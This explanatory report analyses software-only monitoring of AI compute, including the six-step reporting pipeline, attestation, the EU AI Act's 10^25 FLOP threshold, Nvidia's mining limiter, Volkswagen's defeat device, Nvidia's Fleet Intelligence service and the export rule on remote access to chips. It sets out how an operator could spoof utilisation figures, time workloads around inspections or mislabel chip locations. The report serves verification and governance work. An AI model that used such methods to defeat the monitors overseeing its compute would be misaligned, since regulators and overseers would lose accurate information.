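# Software-only monitoring of AI compute when the monitored party controls the hardware

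## Why a report from the prover's own machine proves little

Compute is the processing power that developers use to build and run AI systems. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at the same time. The standard unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with fractional parts. Developers use compute for training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its output is good, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users.

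Governments that want some control over AI have focused on compute partly because data and algorithms are harder to control. Anyone can copy a dataset or an algorithm in minutes, but a large training run needs thousands of physical chips and enough electricity to run them. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes compute as detectable, excludable (a government can stop somebody from buying it) and quantifiable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that it is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

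An inspector who counts the GPUs in a rack cannot tell whether they were used overnight to train a language model or simulate the weather. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that states cannot reliably observe one another's computations. An agreement about computing therefore depends on each side showing the other what it is doing. The paper calls the party that tries to show its compliance the Prover and the party that judges the evidence the Verifier. Here the prover is whoever owns or operates the computers and claims to follow a rule. The verifier might be a regulator, a chipmaker or a treaty partner.

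A verifier's cheapest option is a monitor, a program or device that measures what a computer does and reports it. A limiter also stops or slows the computer when somebody breaks the rule. Every such check assumes that at least one component is trustworthy, usually a secret key inside a chip, which engineers call the root of trust. If the monitor is an ordinary program on the prover's own servers, it is hard to find a component that could serve as the root of trust.

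### From the chip's counter to the regulator's database

Suppose a GPU in the prover's data centre ran at 40% of its peak speed over the past minute, and a regulator wants that figure. It passes through a reporting pipeline of six steps:

1. Counters, small circuits inside the GPU, tally operations, memory accesses and so on. The chipmaker designed them, and the prover cannot easily change them.
2. Firmware, the low-level program on the card itself, reads the counters and makes the values available to the rest of the computer. The chipmaker writes it, though the card sits in the prover's building.
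3. The driver fetches the values. It runs on the host, the server that the GPU plugs into. The chipmaker usually writes the driver too, but the prover's administrators install it and can alter or replace it.
4. The monitor asks the driver for the figure every few seconds, averages it and adds a time and a serial number. It runs on the same host, under the same administrators.
5. The network carries the message out of the building, over equipment that belongs to the prover.
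6. The database stores whatever arrives. The regulator runs it, and has controlled nothing before it.

The prover can therefore change the figure in the driver, in the monitor or as it leaves the machine. The counters themselves are also poorly protected. Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, already counts FLOP, memory accesses and power draw, but Ansari notes that software can access these counters through firmware interfaces, and that they were designed for debugging rather than to resist tampering.

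Sometimes the figure comes from software rather than a counter. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission, describes the usual measure of training efficiency, model FLOP utilisation. It compares how much text the training program processes per second with the most the hardware could process. The developer's own training software supplies the speed, so the pipeline begins on the host.

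If the GPUs run at 20% for a month and the monitor reports this accurately, the database records "20%". It records the same thing if the GPUs run at 40% and someone on the prover's staff makes the monitor send "20%", which is an example of spoofing. The prover can send readings that its own cluster produced in a slow month, which avoids flaws that might expose a clumsy forgery, such as readings too smooth for a real cluster.

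In general, if the prover holds everything that goes into a report, it can produce the same report without having done what the report describes. A report can be written as r = f(x, k), where x is the measurements, f is the monitor's procedure and k is any secret key. A prover that knows f, chooses x and holds k can calculate r′ = f(x′, k) for any x′, and r′ will pass every test that r would have passed. A limiter that acts on the monitor's reading has the same weakness, since the prover can keep it from triggering by supplying a false reading below the limit.

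The verifier can partly avoid this problem by picking an f that nobody can calculate without doing the work, so that a correct answer shows that somebody did it. This helps a prover show that it used its chips, but it doesn't help a verifier who suspects that the prover used them more than it admits.

### Signatures and published source code

Having the monitor sign its reports is often suggested, but it does not stop the prover from forging them if the signing key is a file on the host. A digital signature is a short value that a program calculates from a message and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed that exact message. Because the prover controls the host, it can use the key to sign a false report, so the signature only protects against tampering by others.

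A signed report is reliable only if the prover can neither read the signing key nor alter the source of the signed data. Moving the key into the chip meets the first condition. But if the chip signs any number the driver gives it, the prover can still use the driver to get a valid signature on a false figure.

Publishing the monitor's source code lets the prover check that the monitor does not leak trade secrets and lets outsiders look for mistakes, but it does not show the verifier which program is running. The verifier receives only the program's messages, and a modified copy can send messages in exactly the same format. Asking the program for its hash, a short fingerprint of its file, is the usual way to identify it, but this helps little because a modified program can return the published program's hash. Attestation, a statement about a device and its software signed with a key inside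 the device, is meant to close this gap. Even with attestation, an unmodified monitor passes on whatever data the driver gives it.

### Halving a training run on paper

A false compute figure can matter a lot in the EU, because the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer then has to notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which gives the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, still includes that threshold and the Commission's power to amend it. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission had not committed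 to a change.

The developer calculates the figure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a formula for doing so from hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of GPUs, L the duration in seconds, H the peak speed of each GPU and U the average utilisation. A run on 10,000 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP per second, for 30 days (2.592 million seconds) at 40% utilisation uses 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the threshold. If the prover reports 20% utilisation and leaves the other figures unchanged, the total falls to 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about half the threshold. The 20% figure would not look odd, because Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the normal range for training language models.

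A developer may not even need to lie to report a figure below the threshold. The European Commission (2025) accepts any estimation method as long as the result is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An estimate of 8 × 10^24 for this run would be below the threshold and just within that margin. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions, and a developer who knew the true figure could not honestly report the lower one. But an outsider would struggle to tell whether an underestimate was deliberate or an honest mistake.

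The obvious check is to calculate the compute a second way. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 17.3 trillion tokens gives 1.04 × 10^25 again. Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators ask for both estimates and treat a gap of more than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance. They also concede that the comparison would not detect fraud, and that honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, which is as much as the developer in this example understates its compute. A developer who has halved the reported utilisation can also halve the reported token count to make the two estimates agree.

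The threshold applies to the compute behind one model, and the European Commission lets developers leave out failed experiments, evaluations and the training of certain auxiliary models. A GPU's counters do not record which model an operation was for. Even with a perfect total for the whole cluster, the regulator would therefore depend on the developer to say how much of it to attribute to that model.

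Self-reporting still has some value, because a company has reasons, probably good ones, not to lie. The Commission's enforcement powers over these developers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that false or misleading answers can bring fines. A company's employees might also reveal a lie. But these deterrents depend on someone being able to discover the lie and on a court having power over the liar. A rival state faces no such court.

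Ansari found that the EU's rules, a US executive order that lasted from October 2023 to January 2025, and the UK's voluntary arrangements all rely on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies declare, including their use of compute.

### Three different claims

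Much confusion about verification comes from treating evidence for one claim as evidence for another. A prover might want to establish any of these:

- It did this work. For example, it trained this particular model on this particular data.
- It did this much work. For example, these 10,000 GPUs performed 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days.
- It did no other work. There was no second training run, on these GPUs or on any others.

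Even a flawless record of one training run does not rule out another run in a different building. A compute total for a set of GPUs, however accurate, does not show what they computed and covers only those GPUs. Erben and colleagues make a related distinction between developers who under-report the compute behind a model and developers who never declare the model.

The claim about quantity can mean that the prover did at least a certain amount of work, or at most that amount. The first is comparatively easy to show, because work leaves results that are hard to get otherwise. A threshold requires the second, which involves ruling out other work and therefore needs an upper limit on what the prover could have done. If the verifier is sure that the prover has only 10,000 H100s and cannot exceed 60% of their peak performance, then the prover can perform at most 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. Subtracting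 a proven run of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP leaves room for an undeclared workload of 5.2 × 10^24 FLOP. The verifier has to account for that idle capacity too, and has to be right about the number of chips.

### Renting and owning

The regulator can get much better evidence when the prover rents its GPUs. A cloud company already records which chips a customer had and for how long, for billing, and it often has data on power draw and network traffic as well. The customer does not control those records. For the run above, the bill would show 7.2 million GPU-hours and establish the number of chips, their type and the duration, leaving only the utilisation unknown. At 20% to 60% utilisation, the total is between 5.2 × 10^24 and 1.56 × 10^25 FLOP, so the bill cannot show whether the run crossed the threshold. It does show that someone had 10,000 GPUs for a month, which is enough to justify asking questions.

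Cloud companies may also be able to tell training from other work. Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy from signals such as power and memory traffic. That result comes from cooperative customers, and nobody has systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguise their work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which a developer would notify its government before a large training run, and the cloud company would check the notification before granting access to the chips.

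Relying on cloud providers as witnesses has limits. A customer can split a run among several providers so that each sees only part of it. About 75% of data centres are outside Europe, according to Erben and colleagues, so the EU would need help from other governments to obtain the records. Some developers are also part of the same company as their cloud provider, or closely tied to it, which gives the provider an interest in the outcome.

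A prover that owns its machines has no such witness. The firm that sold the chips, the electricity supplier and perhaps a satellite operator can still help to show that a cluster exists and roughly how big it is. Governments can also require owners to register their clusters, but a register misses clusters below its reporting threshold. The US executive order set that threshold at 10^20 FLOP per second. The 10,000 H100s in the example have a combined peak of 10^19, a tenth of that, yet they pass the EU's training threshold within a month.

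When one state inspects a rival, even a cloud company may not be able to help, because it answers to the government under inspection. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that rivals would need hardware and software that can detect tampering, and joint audits to rule out hidden backdoors. The verifier's evidence then has to come from somewhere the prover's administrators cannot reach, such as inside the chip or at a network tap, a device that copies the traffic on a cable.

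## Two precedents: Nvidia's mining limiter and Volkswagen's emissions software

Two cases from outside AI show how monitoring and limiting software fares when someone can profit by defeating it. In 2021 Nvidia sold graphics cards with a mining limiter that many buyers wanted to remove. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test.

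### Nvidia tries to slow down miners

In 2021, the network behind the cryptocurrency Ethereum paid people, known as miners, to repeat a particular calculation as fast as they could, which GPUs do well. As the price of Ethereum rose, miners bought so many gaming cards that gamers struggled to find any. On 18 February, Nvidia announced in a blog post, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), that the driver for its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and cut the card's hash rate, or mining speed, by about half. The card went on sale a week later. Nvidia also launched a separate line of cards for miners, without display outputs.

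A driver runs on the owner's computer, and AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* predicted that miners would need to hack only one driver to free every RTX 3060. Bryan Del Rizzo, Nvidia's head of public relations for its gaming cards, replied to such doubts in a tweet that appears in TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*. He wrote that the limiter was protected by "a secure handshake between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon, and the BIOS" (the card's firmware). The protection relied on digital signatures, so a driver altered by a miner would fail the check.

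Within weeks, miners had a driver that bypassed the limiter. In March, Nvidia released a test driver, 470.05, that lacked part of the limiter to developers and people who try out early versions of Windows. *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* (Smith, 2021) credits the technology sites HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase with discovering that the card mined at full speed with this driver. Nvidia withdrew the driver, saying that it "inadvertently included code used for internal development" that removed the limit "in some configurations". By then, numerous other sites had copies, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*.

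The card accepted this driver because Nvidia had signed it. The driver had no expiry date, so anyone with a copy could keep using it. Smith notes that the damage could have been worse. The driver was for Windows, while industrial miners mostly use Linux, and some of the limiter's other checks still worked. One checked the width of the connection between the card and the rest of the computer, which is often narrow in machines that hold many mining cards.

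In May Nvidia extended the limiter to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, labeled "Lite Hash Rate" (LHR) on the box, and put a revised version into new RTX 3060s. Smith's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080, 3070, & 3060* (2021) describes new firmware that does not work with drivers older than a set version, so owners cannot go back to a driver from before the limiter. Nvidia could not limit the cards it had already sold, and its *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers* confirmed that the reduced speed applied only to newly manufactured LHR cards.

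NiceHash, a mining software company, partly bypassed the second version of the limiter in August 2021, about three months after LHR cards went on sale, getting them up to 70% of full speed. On 7 May 2022 it announced a release that restored full speed, as The Block's *Crypto mining platform NiceHash says it developed workaround to Nvidia hash rate* (2022) reported the next day. TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Announces That They Have Fully Unlocked NVIDIA Lite Hash Rate Cards* (2022) lists two exceptions, the RTX 3050 and the 12 GB RTX 3080. These cards had a third version of the limiter, and a later release got them to 90% of full speed, according to Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB*.

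Owners had a financial motive to defeat the limiter. Smith estimated that an RTX 3060 mining at full speed earned about $5 a day in profit. If the limiter took half of that, a miner with 1,000 cards could gain roughly $2,500 a day by removing it. Even a partial workaround was worth having, and Wccftech reported that miners were making decent profits at 70% to 80% of full speed.

### Why Ethereum was an easy target

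The limiter had to recognise Ethereum mining from its pattern of computation, which is unusually distinctive. The calculation spends most of its time fetching data from random places in the card's memory, which Smith says makes it easy to tell apart from games and other kinds of computing. AnandTech had not seen the limiter slow down anything else. Miners also could not change the calculation much to disguise it, because the network accepted only the results of that exact algorithm.

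A limiter for AI would be much harder to make effective. Training a language model consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, but so do running a finished model for users and much scientific computing. A developer can also rearrange its training program in many ways and still get a useful model.

Rules about AI compute also tend to depend more on the amount of work than on the kind. A GPU does the same operations in a run just above the EU's threshold as in one just below it. To distinguish them, a limiter would need data on what thousands of other GPUs were doing and for how long, and that data would reach it over the prover's network.

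A limiter can also stop permitted jobs by mistake. Suppose one is as accurate as the classifiers that Ansari cites and misclassifies 5% of permitted jobs and 5% of forbidden ones. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs break a rule, it would stop nine or ten of the forbidden jobs and about 500 permitted ones. A chipmaker with paying customers would narrow the pattern that triggers the limiter until the complaints stopped, which would make the limiter easier to avoid.

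The mining limiter was even weaker because it ran on the owner's machine. Mining programs display their speed, so anyone who tried a workaround could see immediately whether it had worked, and could fail without penalty. When NiceHash succeeded, it announced the result because it wanted miners to use its software, whereas an AI developer that defeated a limiter would keep quiet about it.

Nvidia's card relied on a valid signature to establish that a driver contained the limiter, so better pattern recognition would not have stopped the leaked driver from working. Chipmakers need unrestricted drivers for their own engineers, and releasing one by mistake is enough to let owners bypass the restriction. An expiry date on each driver would help, as would firmware that can later reject a particular version. But the card needs those features before the leak, since an owner who benefits from the leaked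 driver has no reason to install an update that blocks it.

### Volkswagen's cars recognise the test

US regulators test a new car's emissions in a laboratory, where the car runs on rollers and follows a published schedule of speeds. The main American test lasts 1,877 seconds and covers 11.04 miles. Publishing the schedule makes the test fair and repeatable, but it also means carmakers know exactly what the test looks like.

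The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, gave a team at West Virginia University about $69,000 to measure emissions from American diesel cars on real roads. According to *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance* (Carder, Besch and colleagues, 2016), the council hoped to show European legislators that low emissions were feasible. In spring 2013 the team put a portable measuring instrument into three cars and drove them around California on motorways, in cities, and up and down hills. California's Air Resources Board also tested two of the cars in its laboratory.

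*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported results for nitrogen oxides, a group of gases that harm the lungs. The limit was 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | In the laboratory | On the road |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 0.022 g/km | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Volkswagen Passat | 0.016 g/km | 5 to 20 times the limit |
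| BMW | no result | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the hilly route |

A faulty instrument could not explain the gap, because the team's instrument and the laboratory's own equipment agreed on the Passat's nitrogen oxides to within about 10%. Cold engines could not explain it either, since the road tests started with warm ones. The results still allowed an innocent explanation, because the Passat averaged six times the limit on a trip of nearly 4,000 km but met the limit on flat stretches at a steady speed. Thompson and colleagues called the cars A, B and C and confined their conclusions to those three. In September 2015, WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two worst as Volkswagens.

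Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall in December 2014, and the regulators kept investigating. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and California demanded an explanation, and on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, the company admitted to using what US law calls a defeat device. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* describes it as a second set of engine settings, which Volkswagen intended to run only during certification tests.

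In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues later analysed the engine computer's software and worked out how it recognised a test. In normal starting conditions, the software treated every drive as a possible test. It compared distance covered with time elapsed to check whether the car was keeping close to any of the official test schedules. Once the car had strayed from all of them, the software switched to settings that polluted more. The check did not have to be very accurate, because the only mistake that mattered was taking a test for a road trip. If the software mistook a road trip for a test, the car ran clean for a few extra miles. In December 2014, when California was already investigating, some new Passat software also began to check whether the driver had turned the steering wheel, which hardly moves during a test on rollers.

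A defeat device can be much cruder than this. Contag and colleagues found one in the Fiat 500X that relied on a timer, which works because emissions tests are short. In the early 1990s, General Motors sold Cadillacs that polluted more with the air conditioning on, and the official test was then run with it off.

The first notice of violation, in September 2015, covered about 482,000 cars in the United States, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The total rose to about 590,000 after the EPA found the software in larger engines too. The EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that the 2.0-litre cars emitted up to 40 times the standard and the 3.0-litre cars up to nine times. Volkswagen's *The Emissions Issue*, part of its 2015 annual report, puts the number of affected vehicles worldwide at around eleven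 million.

One of the engineers admitted in his plea agreement that he and his colleagues wrote the software when they realised they could not design an engine that met American emissions limits, according to the Justice Department's *Volkswagen Engineer Pleads Guilty*. The company pleaded guilty in 2017, and the department's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* says it had lied to regulators to keep the scheme going.

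### Comparing the two with AI compute

Miners owned their graphics cards but had to defeat software that Nvidia had written. Volkswagen no longer owned the cars, but it had designed their software to deceive a regulator. An AI developer that runs its own data centre has both advantages, because it owns the machines and controls most of the software on them.

The Volkswagen case also shows that a verifier can take an accurate reading and still reach the wrong conclusion. The laboratory's reading for the Passat was correct, since the car's emissions were low during the test. A prover who knows when inspectors are coming can likewise pause an undeclared workload before they arrive and resume it after they leave, so their readings are accurate but miss the workload. Carder and colleagues suggest surprise test schedules and more measurement on the road. For a data centre, that would mean inspecting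 without notice or recording continuously.

An instrument outside Volkswagen's control exposed its cheating, and this is the hardest part of the case to copy for AI compute. Exhaust leaves the car, so outsiders can measure the nitrogen oxides that the law limits. No instrument outside a data centre can measure what a computation is for. An outsider can use heat and electricity use to estimate roughly how hard the machines are working, but training a model, serving users and simulating the climate can all draw the same power. Moment-to-moment changes in power draw provide some clues, but the operator can alter them.

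Access was also easier with cars. Volkswagen had sold hundreds of thousands of them to the public, so researchers could test a few without asking the company. The software stayed in the cars, and Contag and colleagues could still collect more than 900 versions from repair-shop downloads and car-tuning enthusiasts. They found a probable defeat device in 406 of them. A developer's cluster, by contrast, may be the only one of its kind, and its owner decides who has access. The owner can also replace the software overnight and delete the old version.

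The size of the violation also made it easier to detect. The Jetta's emissions were at least 15 times the limit, so an instrument error of 10% made no difference. A developer might need to hide only half of a training run, and honest estimates of training compute can differ by that much. Even a large discrepancy has little effect unless someone is willing to act on it. According to DieselNet, European studies had measured high on-road emissions from diesel cars for several years before the American case, but no regulator had acted.

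## Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence: what the chip signs and what the operator reports

Fleet Intelligence is Nvidia's monitoring service for GPUs in data centres. Nvidia built it to help operators keep their machines running, and in November 2026 also made it one of its measures against chip smuggling. Like the mining limiter, it depends on software that customers run on their own machines, but it only reports and cannot slow a GPU down. On newer chips, a key inside the GPU signs part of the report, and the operator cannot easily forge that signature.

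### Two routes from the GPU to Nvidia

The operator installs a small program, called the agent, on each machine and enrols that machine with a token from Nvidia's website. According to Nvidia's *Fleet Intelligence User Guide (v1.1)*, the machine appears on the operator's dashboard one to five minutes later. The service is free. The agent can read a machine's settings but not change them, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so that operators can check what it collects.

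The agent sends readings such as utilisation, power and temperature to Nvidia's cloud service every minute, unless the operator chooses another interval. The diagrams in Nvidia's *Architecture* show each reading going from the GPU to the driver, then through two more layers of Nvidia software to the agent. All of that software runs on the host, where the operator can alter it.

The integrity check is a form of attestation. Once a day, or whenever the operator asks, the agent requests evidence from the GPU. The GPU measures its own firmware and configuration and signs the result with a key whose certificate leads back to Nvidia. The agent forwards the signed result to a separate Nvidia service, which compares the measurements with reference values that Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

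The signed evidence still has to pass through the host. Intel's own attestation service accepts evidence from Nvidia GPUs, and Intel describes collecting it from the driver on the server. The operator can therefore block the evidence, but changing it would invalidate the signature. The agent also fetches a nonce, a random number used once, which is the standard way to stop someone from resending old evidence.

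### Sorting the data

Nvidia's *Configuration* lists the components that the agent can monitor. Together with the integrity check and the labels that operators add, they give Nvidia these kinds of data:

| Data | Where it comes from | Signed in the GPU? |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the GPU is a genuine Nvidia chip | Key and certificate in the GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
| Whether its firmware and configuration match the reference values | Measurements in the GPU | Yes, on Blackwell and Vera Rubin |
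| Utilisation, clock speed and memory use | GPU, through the host's software | No |
| Power draw and temperature | GPU, through the host's software | No |
| Hardware faults and error codes | GPU and driver | No |
| State of the links between GPUs and between hosts | GPU and network equipment, through the host's software | No |
| Processor, memory and disk use, and software versions | Host | No |
| Compute zone, node group and tags | Operator | No |

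The signature covers only the first two rows. A GPU can pass the integrity check while the operator reports false utilisation, because the check examines the GPU and not the agent or the operating system. An auditor who sees "pass" next to a utilisation graph could easily assume the pass applies to the graph too.

Chips older than Blackwell and Vera Rubin, Nvidia's two latest generations, get no signed evidence. For the previous generation, Hopper, which includes the H100 and H200, every row of the table depends on the host. Smugglers want these chips. In June 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Nvidia's board about recent prosecutions, and the excerpt that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published mentions exports and attempted exports of H100s and H200s worth $160 million. According to Nvidia's *RPM Installation*, the integrity check also does not work for newer chips on machines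 in confidential-computing mode, which protects a customer's data from the operator.

Operators can lengthen the interval between integrity checks, and they can switch off the checks, the readings and the hardware inventory. These options are sensible in a maintenance tool, but anyone using it for compliance would have to insist on particular settings. Even the default leaves 24 hours between checks, which is long enough to move a server by plane. If a GPU passes two checks in a row, Nvidia knows that it was running approved firmware both times, but not what it computed in between.

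A pass also doesn't show where the GPU is. The dashboard groups machines by "compute zone", meaning a data centre, state or country, but the operator creates the zones and assigns machines to them. A new machine starts as "Unassigned". If the operator puts a server in Malaysia into a zone called "Singapore", the dashboard lists it under Singapore. The internet address that the agent's messages come from is weak evidence of location, because the agent can send its traffic through a proxy server, which may be somewhere else. Nvidia has also developed software that estimates a chip's location from network delays, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

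### Silent, missing and idle machines

If a host stops reporting, Nvidia does not know why. Nvidia's *Usage* lists ordinary reasons to unenrol a machine, such as retiring it or fixing a login problem, and a power cut or a new firewall rule would also stop the reports. If 1% of 100,000 GPUs were silent on a given day for reasons like these, Nvidia would have 1,000 GPUs to ask about, and 20 diverted ones would not stand out.

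A long silence is more suspicious, since most outages end within days. With a Blackwell GPU, Nvidia can also ask the provider to run a new integrity check. A provider that still has the GPU can do this quickly, so one that has sold it needs an excuse for not doing it. The signed evidence probably helps most here, although a pass shows only that the provider can still reach the chip, which might be in another building or another country.

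The service has no data on machines that nobody enrolled, so Nvidia would have to use other records to notice that they are missing. For example, if Nvidia shipped 5,000 GPUs to a cloud provider that enrolled only 4,600, Nvidia could ask about the other 400. This only works when Nvidia knows who the final buyer is. Tom's Hardware describes an investigation by C4ADS, a non-profit research group, which found that restricted chips had reached China through shell companies and purchases for research projects. Buyers who get chips in these ways have no reason to enrol them.

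Low utilisation could mean that the provider has too few customers, that the hardware is faulty or that the reading is false. A GPU that reports 5% utilisation while drawing close to its maximum power is not idle, but both numbers pass through the same host, so an operator who alters one can alter the other to match. The power company's own electricity meter would be better evidence, although it would cover the whole building.

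This matters little for maintenance, because an operator that uses the dashboard to find overheating or idle machines would only mislead itself by falsifying the data. Once an auditor reads the same dashboard, the operator may benefit from false data, so the readings can become less reliable even if the software stays the same.

### From optional service to requirement

Nvidia announced the software in December 2025, describing it as "opt-in" and "customer-installed". It also said that its GPUs contained no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. The service became generally available in May 2026.

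The first known requirement came in early November 2026. Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to scarce chips. Participation was otherwise still voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer.

On 30 November Nvidia said it would require some "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The software will be used to verify which chips these companies have and where the chips are, for audits by the US Commerce Department. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export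 control compliance* reports that the announcement came a day before Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, was due to meet congressional committees that wanted to know whether the company had done enough to keep its chips out of China.

TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* reports that Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what happens to a provider that does not comply. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) adds that Nvidia has given neither a start date nor the method for verifying location. The method matters because a compute zone that the provider fills in would be no better evidence for an auditor than a signed letter from the provider.

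Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is a large deployment for a service that became generally available only in May, but Nvidia's cloud business alone runs hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The total does not show how many of the covered GPUs are outside the United States or how many are new enough to produce signed evidence.

Site checks could make up for some of the tool's weaknesses. Tom's Hardware describes a US prosecution of people associated with the server maker Super Micro, whom prosecutors accuse of helping to divert about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia-powered servers to China. The alleged scheme used dummy server shells, and the genuine machines went onward after inspections. An empty shell can't sign an integrity check, so an inspector could detect one by requiring each Blackwell server in the room to pass the check, as long as the inspector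 could be sure that the evidence came from that server and not from a real one elsewhere on the network. Even then, the inspection would establish where the chips were only on that day, and the daily checks could continue to pass if the chips were moved the next morning.

Nvidia makes the chips, certifies their keys, sets the reference values and runs the service that determines whether a GPU passes, and it earns money from the providers it is checking. Warren's letter contrasts the prosecutions with Huang's public statements that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Commerce can send its own inspectors, but it depends on Nvidia for Fleet Intelligence data about problems with Nvidia's customers.

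### The Commerce rule asks who the customer is

A Chinese company can get the use of restricted chips by renting them as well as by smuggling them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) says that in the mid-2020s, companies based in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced AI chips but apparently could rent time on them in countries such as Malaysia. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls for the Commerce Department, had advised that its rules did not cover selling computing power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's reasoning that the provider ships nothing to the user.

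BIS changed this with an interim rule that it published and put into effect on 19 November 2026. The rule requires a supplier to have a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in one of a group of countries under US arms embargoes that includes China.

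"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure, citing TechCrunch. At 40% utilisation, 750 H100s would take a little over a year to perform the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's presumption applies.

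The rule also covers data centres that already have their chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that a data centre that later starts providing this kind of access needs authorisation, even though the chips have not moved. Data centres that were already providing it have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to obtain a licence if they want to continue.

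Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 1,000 Blackwell GPUs, each more powerful than an H100, to a Japanese car company. When the lease ends a year later, a Singaporean firm with a parent company in Shenzhen rents the same machines. The provider now needs a licence. But the GPUs have the same keys, run the same firmware and stand in the same racks, so they pass the same integrity checks. If both customers train models, utilisation and temperature may also look much the same. Fleet Intelligence's reports could be completely accurate throughout and still not show that the GPUs have gone to a customer for whom the provider needs a licence.

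The threshold counts the computing power a customer has access to, so utilisation does not help determine whether a customer exceeds it. A Chinese company that rents 1,000 of these GPUs and leaves them idle is still over the threshold.

Intermediaries make the customer even harder to identify. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule extends to a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a restricted company. The name on the rental contract doesn't reveal this, so someone has to find out whom the customer is working for.

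One exception lets restricted companies use the chips without a licence solely for commercial recommender systems, which rank products or posts for users, if somebody files a report with BIS. The Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) notes that systems incorporating generative models do not qualify. An auditor would struggle to use power and utilisation readings to distinguish qualifying systems from those that incorporate generative models, especially if the operator could edit the readings.

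The evidence that would answer these questions is mostly commercial: contracts, payments, ownership records and logs of which customer had which machine. BIS has sought it by requiring suppliers to obtain information about a data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough, BIS presumes that the supplier knew about the prohibited use. A data centre that refuses to answer may therefore find it hard to buy more chips.

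The provider writes most of these records, which is their weak point. A cloud company can provide useful evidence about its customers' training runs, but under the Commerce rule it is the prover. It could lose a restricted customer's business by reporting that customer, so its customer list needs to be checked against bank records, company registers and other sources it does not control.

### What the tool is good for

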